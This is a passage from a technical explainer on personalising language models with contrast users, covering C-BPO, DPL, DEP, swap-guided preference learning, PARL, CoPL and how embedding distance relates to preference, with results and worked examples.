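Alpha has to come from somewhere, and C-BPO estimates it once for each user before training. The recipe adapts a method that Elkan and Noto published in 2008 for ordinary positive-unlabelled data:

1. Turn all the texts into embeddings and train a classifier to tell the target user's texts from other people's. For any text, it outputs a probability that the target user wrote it.
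2. Apply the classifier to some of the target user's texts that it did not train on, and call the average output $c$.
3. Apply it to the other people's texts, take the average output, and divide by $c$.

If the classifier's average output is 0.8 on Ana's held-out reviews and 0.24 on everyone else's, $\alpha$ is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. Dividing by 0.8 corrects for low outputs, because a classifier that gives Ana's own reviews only 0.8 will also give too low a score to reviews that resemble hers.

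A perfect classifier would give every text by someone else a probability of zero, since Ana wrote none of them. Alpha would then be zero and C-BPO would reduce to BCO, however much Ana and the others had in common. The estimate therefore reflects how easily this classifier mistakes other people's texts for Ana's from these embeddings, which is related to preference overlap but not the same thing. In practice it seems to work tolerably. With randomly chosen contrast users, the estimate was close to the best value that Ma, Zhao and colleagues found by trying several, and the best value was higher when they chose contrast users who resembled the target user.

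### How well C-BPO works

The main experiment used Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP. Each user's training began from a version of the model that had already learned the task from other people's texts. The negatives were texts drawn at random from other users, as many as the target user had written. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Method | Negative examples | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
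|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | none | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | other users' texts | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | other users' texts | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | the model's own attempts | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | other users' texts, corrected | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

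The comparison with BCO matters most, because BCO used the same kind of data but lacked the correction. C-BPO beat it by 0.018 to 0.038. The separate running averages also distinguish the two methods, but they should matter little when both groups are the same size.

CoPE has the model write several attempts at each of the user's past tasks, uses a poor one as the negative example, and trains with DPO. It uses no texts by other people as negatives, yet on abstracts it improved on fine-tuning by 0.014, compared with 0.020 for C-BPO. On the other four tasks, its improvement was less than half of C-BPO's. So having some negative example explains part of C-BPO's advantage, and most of it on abstracts. Ma, Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so C-BPO's 0.006 lead over CoPE on abstracts is hard to interpret.

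The users had also written unusually many texts, on average between about 260 and 1,300 depending on the task, while a typical user in Chatbot Arena-Personalized has only a few preference pairs. Ma, Zhao and colleagues found that when they used only a small part of a user's history, adding more texts from other people could make the results worse.

To check whether the correction protects shared preferences, they ran a separate test on a group of users with similar histories. They first fine-tuned a model on the whole group. Then they personalised it for one member, using the rest as contrast users, and measured how the probability of the others' words changed. BCO lowered it sharply, while under C-BPO it stayed higher and steadier. The theory predicts this result, but the test cannot rule out that C-BPO simply penalises everything in the other users' texts less, whether shared or not.

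C-BPO also requires whoever trains the model to have other users' raw texts in one place, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues list as a privacy risk. The method therefore can't be used where personal texts have to stay on people's own devices.

### Comparing people who wrote about the same thing

C-BPO compares Ana's review of one film with Ben's review of another, so some of the difference between the reviews comes from the films. The model sees which film each review is about, which should help, but a more direct solution is to compare people only where they wrote about the same thing. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for Amazon reviews, using a method called Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL).

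DPL guides a generator by putting a description of the user into its prompt, without any training. When Ana wants a review of a new film, a search retrieves her eight most relevant past reviews. For each of these, DPL collects other people's reviews of the same film, turns them into embeddings and sorts the reviewers into five clusters. It discards Ana's cluster and takes the most central person from each of the other four as the contrast users for that film.

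A language model then compares the four reviews with Ana's and describes how hers differs in writing style, emotional tone, and how it develops ideas. Qiu and colleagues argue that without fixed headings like these, the model might list differences that are irrelevant to the task. After all eight comparisons, the same model condenses the descriptions and Ana's own reviews into a profile, then uses it to write the new review.

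This handles preference overlap very differently from C-BPO because it doesn't lower the probability of Ben's words. If both reviews end with a verdict, the description of the differences leaves that out, but the generator can still write one. Ana's own reviews also go into the profile, so a trait she shares with everyone can still appear there.

On film and television reviews, Qiu and colleagues' generator (a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters) had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.228 with no information about the user, 0.284 with a summary of the user's retrieved reviews, and 0.294 with DPL. DPL improved on the summary by similar amounts for music (0.011) and books (0.014). Comparing the user with other people therefore helps, but much less than using the user's own history. A rival method that showed the summarising model a single review by another person scored 0.287, which suggests that even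 a crude comparison may capture a little of the benefit.

Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tested DPL again in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, with less clear results. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, DPL scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1 for books and films than putting past reviews into the prompt (0.339 against 0.340 on books). It scored higher on METEOR, which also gives credit for related word forms and synonyms (0.300 against 0.274). With a 7-billion-parameter generator, DPL scored higher on both measures. A strong model may infer from the reviews much of what DPL states explicitly.

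Their own method, Difference-aware Embedding-based Personalization (DEP), grew out of two complaints about descriptions in words. A fixed set of headings can miss what is distinctive about someone, and other people's reviews take up a lot of room in a prompt. DEP subtracts embeddings instead. For each of the user's retrieved reviews, it finds the other people who reviewed the same item and computes

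$$e_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(e_{\text{user}} - e_j\right)$$

where $e_{\text{user}}$ is the embedding of the user's review, $e_j$ is the embedding of the review by the $j$-th of the other people, and $m$ is their number. This is the same as subtracting the average of the others from the user's embedding. If Ana's review is at (0.8, 0.1) and two other reviews of the film are at (0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3), their average is (0.5, 0.4) and the difference is (0.3, −0.3). Whatever the reviews have in common, such as the plot of the film, should largely cancel out.

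DEP compares Ana's review with those of everyone else who reviewed the film, whereas DPL uses only a few representatives. The average of many reviews is close to a typical review of the film, so the difference between that average and Ana's review describes Ana. If only one other person reviewed the film, the difference reflects that person's quirks as much as hers.

Embeddings also contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to how someone writes. DEP therefore passes both the difference and the user's original embedding through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses a vector into a short code in which most entries are close to zero. Another small network converts the codes into soft prompts, which are vectors that take the place of word embeddings in the generator's input. Training keeps the generator frozen and adjusts only the two small networks, so that the generator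 gets better at reproducing the reviews users wrote.

Qiu and colleagues report that DEP consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with. Its advantage over DPL doesn't show that subtraction is better than description, because DEP was trained on real reviews and DPL involved no training. PPlug is a better comparison because it also trains a network to turn a user's history into a vector for the generator, but without using other users' data. DEP outperformed PPlug too, although DEP's sparse autoencoder is another difference between them.

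### An opposite user who does not exist

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a method for training a reward model, designed to fix a fault in Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which represents each user as an embedding. The method contrasts the target user with an artificial user who makes exactly the opposite choices.

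The fault is posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same embedding for every user and the decoder learns to ignore it. The model then works like an ordinary reward model, even though it nominally takes the user into account. Researchers have long known of this problem in variational autoencoders, the type of network VPL is modelled on, but Kim and Kim believe they are the first to report it in preference learning.

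It comes from the way VPL trains. For each user, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over possible embeddings, with a mean and a variance for each number in the embedding. VPL then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z \mid \text{user's pairs})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the user embedding, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $\beta$ is again a constant, this time the weight of the penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far $q$ is from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users. But the encoder can avoid it by giving every user the standard bell curve. This barely reduces the decoder's accuracy if the decoder can already predict most choices from the query and the two responses. Early in training the embeddings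 are mostly noise, so the decoder tends to rely on the text, and the encoder then gets hardly any signal to improve.

Kim and Kim found a simple way to detect collapse. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's preference pairs and gave the result to the encoder. The swap made no difference in a collapsed model, but in a healthy one it changed the mean from $\mu$ to roughly $-\mu$ and left the variance the same. This makes sense because someone who reverses all your choices has the opposite tastes but gives just as much evidence about them.

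Their method turns this observation into a training target. It adds a loss that is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the variances match:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(v, v_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

In this formula, $v$ is the logarithm of the variance, $\eta$ balances the two parts, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. An encoder that gives Ana and her opposite the same mean therefore receives the full first part of the penalty.

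The method has two further components. The first is a flow, a series of transformations that turns the encoder's bell curve into a more complicated shape. To guide the flow, the encoder outputs an extra vector for the real user and another for the opposite user. Half the difference between these vectors controls how the flow shifts the embedding, because the difference changes sign when the user's choices are reversed. Half their sum controls how the flow stretches the embedding. The second component lets the decoder rely more on the embedding when it is more informative.

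The hardest test simulated four types of user, who chose responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or obedience to instructions, as scored by GPT-4. With a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters, VPL predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, no better than an ordinary reward model's 57.4%. Its embeddings had collapsed completely, with none of their numbers varying noticeably between users. Swap-guided learning predicted 62.2% correctly, and 96% of the numbers in its embeddings varied. With only two types of user, it beat VPL by about one percentage point.

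The penalty itself seems to contribute little. When it was added to VPL alone, this model still collapsed fully, with an accuracy of 57.2%. With the other two components in place, removing the penalty lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.1%. The flow produced most of the improvement, and the opposite user matters mainly through the flow. When Kim and Kim kept the penalty but used a standard flow that does not separate the two halves, accuracy was 60.6%. The penalty did help when 25% of the training choices were deliberately wrong, though that test used a smaller model and also left out the adjustable decoder.

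An embedding can avoid collapse and still not be useful. With two types of user, VPL at one setting had embeddings in which 91% of the numbers varied, but it correctly predicted only 62.7% of choices, compared with 62.6% for the ordinary reward model. The encoder recorded differences between users that did not help predict their choices.

Contrasting a user with their opposite also cannot show which of their preferences are matters of taste. The woman in the kettle example dislikes both dangerous advice and chattiness, and the swap reverses both dislikes, so her opposite prefers bleach. A real contrast user could show which dislike was a matter of taste, because they would also reject the bleach. The swap does make the embedding depend on the user's choices, which any method that relies on user embeddings needs.

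Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, have since adopted the penalty for this purpose. Their system infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model. One test measured how much accuracy the model of a person's values lost when it was given someone else's embedding. On the World Values Survey, the person's own embedding was 8.7 percentage points better, compared with 6.6 points for PAL, which describes users by a few prototypes. Eldagla and colleagues found no such advantage on PRISM and Community Alignment. One possible reason is that people disagree more, and more consistently, about religion and politics than about chatbot responses. VISTA's comparison doesn't isolate the swap penalty, so it is not evidence that the penalty caused the improvement.

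### Doing without other users

Qiu and colleagues' method, PARL, trains a model to write criteria from a user's past texts. Its negatives are language models' imitations of the target user, so it needs no contrast users. Combined with a judge, the trained model amounts to a personalised reward model, although Qiu and colleagues present it as a tool for evaluating generators.

PARL compares each of the user's texts with five imitations. One comes from a model with no information about the user, and one from a model with some of the user's past texts in its prompt. The other three come from models trained with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. Preference overlap does no direct harm here, because PARL rewards the difference between the two texts' scores, and a criterion that both texts meet adds the same amount to each score.

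Qiu and colleagues tested the criteria by counting how often a text met all of them. On Amazon reviews, with the version of PARL that also rewards a high score for the user's own text, users' real reviews passed 93.1% of the time. Reviews from the model without user information passed 27.2% of the time, and those from the model with past reviews in its prompt passed 32.5% of the time. But the best imitator, trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, passed 90.5% of the time. The gap was wider on Reddit posts, where users' real posts passed 84.8% of the time and the best imitator's passed 77.0%.

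The contrast is essential to this. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the criteria only for fitting the user's own text, nearly every review met them, no matter who or what had written it. Without any training, the same language model wrote criteria that were met by 93.1% of real reviews and 93.0% of the best imitations. It produced usable criteria for only 49% of users.

It seems unlikely that PARL learned only to recognise its five training imitators, because outputs from nine other personalisation methods passed at most 86.7% of the time, which is below the rate for real reviews. But all of these ran on the same underlying model. The results also don't settle whether the criteria partly detect machine writing in general. The fine-tuned imitations pass nearly as often as the real reviews despite being machine-written, which counts against the idea, but fine-tuning on human reviews also makes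 a model's writing look more human.

A method without contrast users relies more on the user's own history. With only two past reviews, PARL's criteria favoured the best imitator over the real user by 0.7 percentage points. With five reviews they favoured the real user by 0.2 points, and with ten by 2.6. PARL still learns from other people, since the model that writes the criteria was trained on the histories of about 2,200 reviewers. But it never treats one person's text as a bad example for another, and once trained it needs only the history of the user it is applied to.

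Comparing Ana's review with another person's real review of the same film would test whether the criteria describe her in particular. This would be a harder test than using any imitation, because a person wrote each review and the two would differ only in whose taste they reflect.

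## How is the distance between two users measured?

In P-Check, Seo and Lee measure the distance between two users by turning each user's summary into a vector and comparing the vectors. They pick contrast users whose summaries are far from the target user's.

### Turning a user into a vector

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The list has the same length however long the text is, typically several hundred numbers or more, so each text becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training places texts with similar meanings near each other. For example, "How do I descale a kettle?" should be close to "removing limescale from kettles" and far from a question about the afterlife.

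Seo and Lee embed the user summary, so each user is a single point. Ma, Zhao and colleagues compared near and distant contrast users in one of their experiments with C-BPO. They used the model BGE-M3 to embed each text in a user's history separately, so each user is a set of points. The distance from a text to such a set can be measured in several ways, such as to its centre or to its nearest point, and they do not specify which they used.

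The two usual measures for a pair of vectors $a$ and $b$ are cosine similarity and Euclidean distance:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad d(a,b) = \|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so two vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0 whatever their lengths. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points. Subtracting cosine similarity from 1 gives a distance, which *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses to compare the messages people type to chatbots.

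It often makes no difference which measure one picks, because developers commonly rescale embeddings to length 1. In that case

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

A cosine of 0.5 then means a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 means a distance of 1.41. A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, so both measures rank users in the same order.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank users differently when their vectors have different lengths. For example, if the target user is at (1, 0) and two other users are at (3, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the user at (3, 0) is closer to the target by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.6), but the user at (0.6, 0.8) is closer by Euclidean distance (0.89 versus 2).

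### P-Check's two-stage search

P-Check first sorts users into clusters. It embeds every summary with a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and runs K-means on the embeddings. K-means starts with provisional centres, assigns each user to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its users (the centroid). It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Seo and Lee chose ten clusters using the silhouette coefficient on the PRISM training users. For each user, let $a$ be the average distance to the others in the same cluster and $b$ the average distance to the users in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all users. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and falls to about 0 if the borders between clusters are arbitrary. Seo and Lee do not report the coefficient for ten clusters, so it could be low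 even if it was the highest they found.

For each target user, P-Check takes candidates from the cluster whose centroid is farthest from the centroid of the target's own cluster. It then encodes each candidate's summary together with the current query, does the same for the target user, and keeps the three candidates whose new vectors are farthest from the target's.

Seo and Lee do not name the distance measure. If the vectors have length 1, the choice of measure cannot affect the final ranking of candidates. It could affect which cluster is farthest, because the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and gets shorter the more they differ.

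The query matters because people want different things in different situations. In an invented example, Ana likes plans and figures, but her summary adds that she wants sympathy when a question is personal. Ben likes warm, chatty responses, and Carla likes chatty responses, preferably with jokes. Dan likes plans and figures whatever the subject. Ana's query is how to cope with the death of her dog.

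| | Summary alone | Distance from Ana | Summary with query | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | | (0.6, 0.8) | |
| Ben | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.90 | (0, 1) | 0.63 |
| Carla | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.41 |
| Dan | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.60 |

Based on the summaries alone, Ben is farthest from Ana. When the query is included, he is the closest of the three, since he and Ana both want some warmth in this case. If Ben and Carla belong to the farthest cluster and P-Check selects only one contrast user, including the query changes the selection from Ben to Carla.

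Dan is now farther from Ana than either of them, but P-Check cannot choose him because his summary puts him in Ana's cluster. The clustering does not use the query, so the query can reorder the candidates but not add or remove any.

Clustering mainly reduces the amount of encoding. Suppose there are 500 users with ten queries each. The embedding model would run 2.5 million times to encode every summary with every query. With ten clusters of 50 users, it runs 51 times per query (50 candidates and the target), or 255,000 times, plus 500 times to encode the summaries alone. Comparing the finished vectors takes little compute. If P-Check ignored the query, it could compare all 124,750 pairs of users in moments and would not need clusters. The full search would also be feasible for a dataset the size of PRISM, but Seo and Lee designed their method with much larger pools of users in mind.

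With this shortcut, one unusual group of users could supply the contrast for most of the population, because everyone in a cluster gets the same farthest cluster and several clusters may share one. For example, if four centroids lay on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, users in the first three clusters would all get their contrast users from the fourth.

Adding the query helps only if the embedding model, processing both texts together, gives more weight to the part of the summary that bears on the query (here, Ana's remark about personal questions). If the model just added the same vector to everyone's summary, the Euclidean distances between users would not change. Seo and Lee plot how the vectors move when they add a query. The plot shows that the query has an effect, but not that it brings out the relevant preferences.

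One can train a model to do this. *Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the payments company Ant Group that gives the same customer a different embedding for each instruction. The system takes payment records, searches and other data along with an instruction, such as identifying the customer's favourite kinds of restaurant. Training pulls the customer's embedding towards that of the right answer and pushes it away from those of other customers' answers. The embedding for a question about restaurants can therefore leave out irrelevant purchases. P-Check uses a general embedding model with no such training on users.

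### Vectors learned from choices

Any user with a summary can have a text embedding, but two users' choices are more direct evidence of whether they agree. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) learns user embeddings from these choices, using a method borrowed from recommender systems, which suggest films or products that similar customers liked.

CoPL (Collaborative Preference Learning) draws a graph with a node for each user and each response. A positive edge links a user to every response they chose, and a negative edge links them to every response they rejected. All nodes start with random vectors. In each round, a user's vector $e_u$ takes in the vectors $e_r$ of the responses linked to it:

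$$e_u^{\text{new}} = \psi\Big(W_0 e_u + \sum_{r\ \text{chosen}} \alpha_{ur}\,[W_1 e_r + W_2 (e_r \odot e_u)] + \sum_{r\ \text{rejected}} \beta_{ur}\,[W_3 e_r + W_4 (e_r \odot e_u)]\Big)$$

The matrices $W$ are learned, with separate ones for chosen and rejected responses. Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale down nodes with many edges, and $\psi$ is a simple non-linear function. Each response's vector is updated from its users in the same way. After a few rounds, a user's score for a response is $e_u \cdot e_r$, and training fits these scores to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry penalty.

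Several rounds let the model compare users who never judged the same response. Suppose Ana and Ben have judged no responses in common, but each has judged some of the same responses as Carla. If both agree with Carla, Ana's and Ben's vectors will tend to end up close together. This calculation does not use the text of the responses, so what users write about can affect the distance between them only through their choices.

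The choice of distance matters for these vectors. Doubling the length of $e_u$ doubles the gap between any two scores but never changes which response scores higher. Cosine similarity therefore compares how two users rank responses, while Euclidean distance also depends on how strong their preferences are.

A new user has no node in the graph. CoPL finds existing users who chose some of the same responses and gives the newcomer a weighted average of their vectors. To set the weights, it checks how well each neighbour $u$ predicts the choices of the new user $v$:

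$$\gamma_{u} = \sum_{(a,b)} \log \sigma(e_u \cdot e_a - e_u \cdot e_b), \qquad w_{u} = \frac{e^{\gamma_{u}/\kappa}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\gamma_{u'}/\kappa}}$$

The first sum runs over the new user's pairs, where $a$ is the chosen response and $b$ is the rejected one. The constant $\kappa$ controls how much extra weight the average gives to the best predictors. Computing the average requires no further training. Suppose the new user has made two choices. One neighbour's vector gives those choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another's gives them 0.4 and 0.5. With $\kappa = 1$, the weights are proportional to the products, 0.72 and 0.20, so the first neighbour gets 78% of the weight.

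Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users from the same four groups that Kim and Kim used. Each user supplied 16 preference pairs. A reward model built on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters used the vectors to score responses it had not seen. For new users, it predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, compared with 55.7% for a reward model that ignores the user and 54.0% for VPL. Separate reward models trained with knowledge of the groups reached 61.3%, so there was little room for improvement. Using a plain average of the neighbours' vectors gave 59.9%.

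A plot of the learned vectors shows users from the same group close together, while in the plots for VPL and PAL, users from different groups are mixed together. The graph model predicted 90% of known users' held-out choices between responses already in the graph, compared with 62.6% for the reward model on new responses. The vectors therefore seem to capture these users' tastes well, and the harder part is telling whether a new text suits them.

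But the simulated data suits CoPL. Everyone in a group has the same preferences, and all the users judged pairs from a fixed set of about 26,000, so each pair had about six judges on average. In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people asked their own questions, so they mostly judged responses that nobody else saw. A graph of those choices would have hardly any paths from one user to another.

VPL does not need shared responses. Its encoder takes the text of a user's preference pairs as input, so it can place a new user once a few pairs are labelled. But if its embeddings collapse, as they did in Kim and Kim's hardest test, the remaining noise determines which user is "farthest".

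P-Check also needs preference pairs, but it summarises each user's pairs in text and measures the distance between the summaries. It can therefore compare users who have no responses in common. The method assumes that users whose summaries are far apart as texts want different things.

### Does a large distance mean different preferences?

That assumption can fail in both directions. Suppose one user asks only about marathons and another only about tomatoes, but both want short lists with figures. The text of their histories is very different, yet a response written to please one would also please the other, so it would be a false negative. Conversely, two people can ask about abortion in the same dry tone and want opposite things from the response.

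Seo and Lee's summaries should reduce the problem of topics, because their prompt covers tastes in style, tone and structure, though it also covers content and lists topics as an example. Ma, Zhao and colleagues embed the raw texts, which does nothing to limit the influence of topics, and cite earlier work for the idea that such embeddings reflect what a user is like. DPL and DEP largely avoid the problem by comparing only reviews of the same item. Summaries don't solve the opposite problem, because opposite tastes can be described with exactly the same words, as in "prefers short answers to long ones" and "prefers long answers to short ones".

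In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether embeddings track agreement. They used 11 datasets from online consultations, mostly on political subjects, in which 1,462 people wrote their views and voted on or rated other statements. If embedding distance reflects preference, people should approve more of statements close to their own text.

Distance partly predicts which statements people prefer. In the datasets with yes-or-no votes, people approved of the nearest fifth of statements 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the farthest fifth. Blair and colleagues also took pairs of statements that one person had rated differently and checked whether the preferred one was closer by cosine similarity. It was closer in 57.8% to 65.2% of pairs across four widely used embedding models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

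To make the wording conflict with the opinion, they then had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts. One kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. For example, one participant wanted something to be legal and religion to have no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" gave a text with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a text that expressed the same opinion in new words had a similarity of 0.82. Across 875 such cases, the best of the four models placed the text with the same opinion closer to the original 48.3% of the time, and the others did so 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% of the time. BGE-large, which belongs to the same family as the model in Ma, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, scored lowest.

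Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting each embedding into a part that carries the opinion and a part that carries everything else, such as wording and style. If the two parts are at right angles, the cosine of two vectors of length 1 is a sum:

$$\cos(a,x) = a_{\text{opinion}} \cdot x_{\text{opinion}} + a_{\text{rest}} \cdot x_{\text{rest}}$$

The reversed text's 0.87 might be −0.10 for opinion plus 0.97 for the rest, and the matching text's 0.82 might be 0.30 plus 0.52. The totals are real, but the split is invented. The second term outweighs the first. This is less of a problem in ordinary data because people who share an opinion often share a vocabulary too.

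Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in ordinary data comes almost entirely from wording and similar features. That seems too strong, because the rewritten texts make wording as misleading as possible, which would also hide a real but smaller opinion signal. People who disagree rarely write texts that differ by only two words, so the scores of around 60% are a better guide to how embeddings behave in practice.

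Their own remedy also shows that the embeddings contain information about opinions. For each topic, they used some of the participants' votes to learn a matrix $L$ that projects the embeddings into 20 dimensions, and measured distance there:

$$d_L(a,x) = \|L^\top a - L^\top x\|$$

With the best of the four embedding models, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6% on the ordinary data and from 48.3% to 81.1% on the rewritten texts. A version of the embedding model retrained on artificial examples scored 68.6% on the ordinary data, and about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough to beat it. In principle, someone could improve P-Check's search in the same way, by learning from users' choices which directions in the summary embeddings matter.

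All this concerns the distance from a person's text to a statement, but P-Check needs the distance between two users. Blair and colleagues report one preliminary result on this. They clustered participants on Remesh, one of the consultation platforms, by their embeddings and found that people agreed more with comments from their own cluster than with comments from others. The gap was larger with the retrained and projected embeddings than with the original ones. This is encouraging for any search based on clusters, but the participants were stating political opinions, and preferences about a chatbot's tone or level of detail may be harder to detect in a person's text.

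P-Check takes users from the far end of the distance scale, so it needs only a rough measure. But users with odd topics or oddly worded summaries also tend to be at that end.

Summaries that describe different people may still not lead to different responses. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) simulated users in two ways. First, they gave a reward model written descriptions of 500 people and had it score eight good responses to each prompt as each person would. On close to 90% of prompts, most of these simulated people had the same favourite. Second, they gave each simulated user a different weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and a majority shared a favourite on only about half of the prompts. The first result may not apply fully to P-Check, because a reward model trained on average taste may be bad at judging as different people would, and P-Check has stronger language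 models write a new response for each contrast user. Still, it suggests that descriptions can vary a great deal while the preferences a model derives from them hardly vary.

No published measurement seems to show whether the distance between two users' summaries predicts how often they disagree about responses. Seo and Lee do not report one, and PRISM has little data for one because two people rarely judged the same pair. The simulated users in *PersonalLLM* would allow a first test. Their weights are known, so anyone can count how often two of them rank a pair of responses differently. A language model could then summarise each user's choices, and the test would check whether the summaries of users who disagree more lie farther apart. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users behave like real people, so a convincing test would still need many real people to judge the same responses.

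## Why choose users who differ from the target user?

P-Check chooses its contrast users from those most distant from the target user. The target user is less likely to enjoy a response meant for someone very different, so fewer contrast examples should be false negatives. If such a response is worse than the chosen one in some respect, that should be because the users' tastes differ. Seo and Lee say they want contrasts along the target user's "preference axes", meaning the respects in which this user's taste stands out.

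The woman in the kettle example likes terse answers. If her contrast user does too, a language model might write him three plain lines about vinegar. These are almost exactly what she chose, so she would probably have liked them too. She is more likely to dislike the four cheerful paragraphs written for a contrast user who likes long explanations.

Here are some invented scores for the four responses, on a scale of 1 to 10:

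| | Safe to use | Only a few lines | No cheerful chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rejected response (bleach) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| For the other terse reader | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| For the reader who likes long explanations | 9 | 2 | 2 |

When the negative pool contains only the rejected response, every criterion has a saliency of zero because that response does equally badly on all three. Adding the terse reader's response gives the length criterion all the weight. This weighting depends on a single point that the judge took off for length, even though it looks sensible. If the judge had taken the point off for safety instead, safety would have all the weight.

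If P-Check adds the long explanation instead, length and chat get a weight of 0.5 each and safety gets none. Changing the explanation's length score from 2 to 3 only moves these weights to 0.38 and 0.62. Noise in the scores therefore changes the weights much more when the contrast user is similar to the target user.

### Far, random and near users compared

Ma, Zhao and colleagues directly tested the choice of contrast users with C-BPO, which uses other people's texts as negative examples. They built three equally large sets of negative examples: the texts farthest from the target user's history by Euclidean distance between embeddings, the texts nearest to it, and a random selection. They trained C-BPO, BCO and KTO on each set and compared all three methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts. BCO and KTO lack C-BPO's correction for preference overlap.

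C-BPO improved the generator with all three sets, most of all with the farthest texts. BCO and KTO did much worse with the nearest texts than with random ones. They gained little from the farthest texts and still scored below fine-tuning. Ma, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on other tasks.

Even with the most distant contrast users, BCO and KTO did worse than fine-tuning, which uses no negative examples, so the contrast users did more harm than good. One likely reason is that even distant users have the same basic requirements for the task as the target user, so choosing them doesn't replace the correction.

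The loss function shows why near texts are especially harmful. For a negative example with reward $r$ and reference point $\delta$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{dr}\big[-\log\sigma(-(r-\delta))\big] = \sigma(r-\delta)$$

This slope sets how strongly training pushes the reward down. It is 0.73 for a text whose reward is 1 above $\delta$, 0.5 for one exactly at $\delta$, and 0.05 for one that is 3 below. BCO therefore pushes the reward down most strongly for the texts by other people that the model currently rates highest. Once the model has learned something about Ana, these tend to be the texts most like her own.

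The best value of $\alpha$ was higher for the nearest texts and lower for the farthest ones. This makes sense, because $\alpha$ affects when the negative examples stop having any influence. If Ana's texts are all a distance $m$ above $\delta$ and everyone else's are $m$ below it, the corrected term reaches zero when

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) = \alpha \log(1+e^{m})$$

This happens at $m = 0.35$ when $\alpha$ is 0.6, at 0.84 when it is 0.3, and at 1.62 when it is 0.1. With a low $\alpha$, training keeps lowering the scores of other people's texts for much longer, which is safe only if those texts have little in common with Ana's.

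The test is good evidence that distant contrast texts help C-BPO, but it is less clear that they help by revealing the user's taste. The embeddings represent whole texts, so distance depends partly on subject. For a researcher in computer vision, the farthest abstracts might come from medicine, and a model trained against them could learn to favour the vocabulary of computer vision. This would improve the ROUGE score without the model learning more about how the researcher writes. The generator's input already includes the paper's title and keywords, which should limit the effect but may not remove it.

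The test also compares only the nearest texts, the farthest texts and a random selection. The datasets contain between about 7,000 and 32,000 texts by other people, many times more than a target user wrote. If each negative set was as large as the user's own history and came from this whole pool, the farthest set contained only the most distant 1 to 4% of texts. Moderately distant texts might have worked even better, and the random selection can't test this because it mixes all distances.

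Seo and Lee do not compare far, random and near users for P-Check. Their ablation removes the contrast users, so it cannot show whether those users' distance from the target user matters. C-BPO's result may not carry over, because P-Check's contrast examples are synthetic responses to a single query rather than real texts about many subjects.

### The problem of easy negatives

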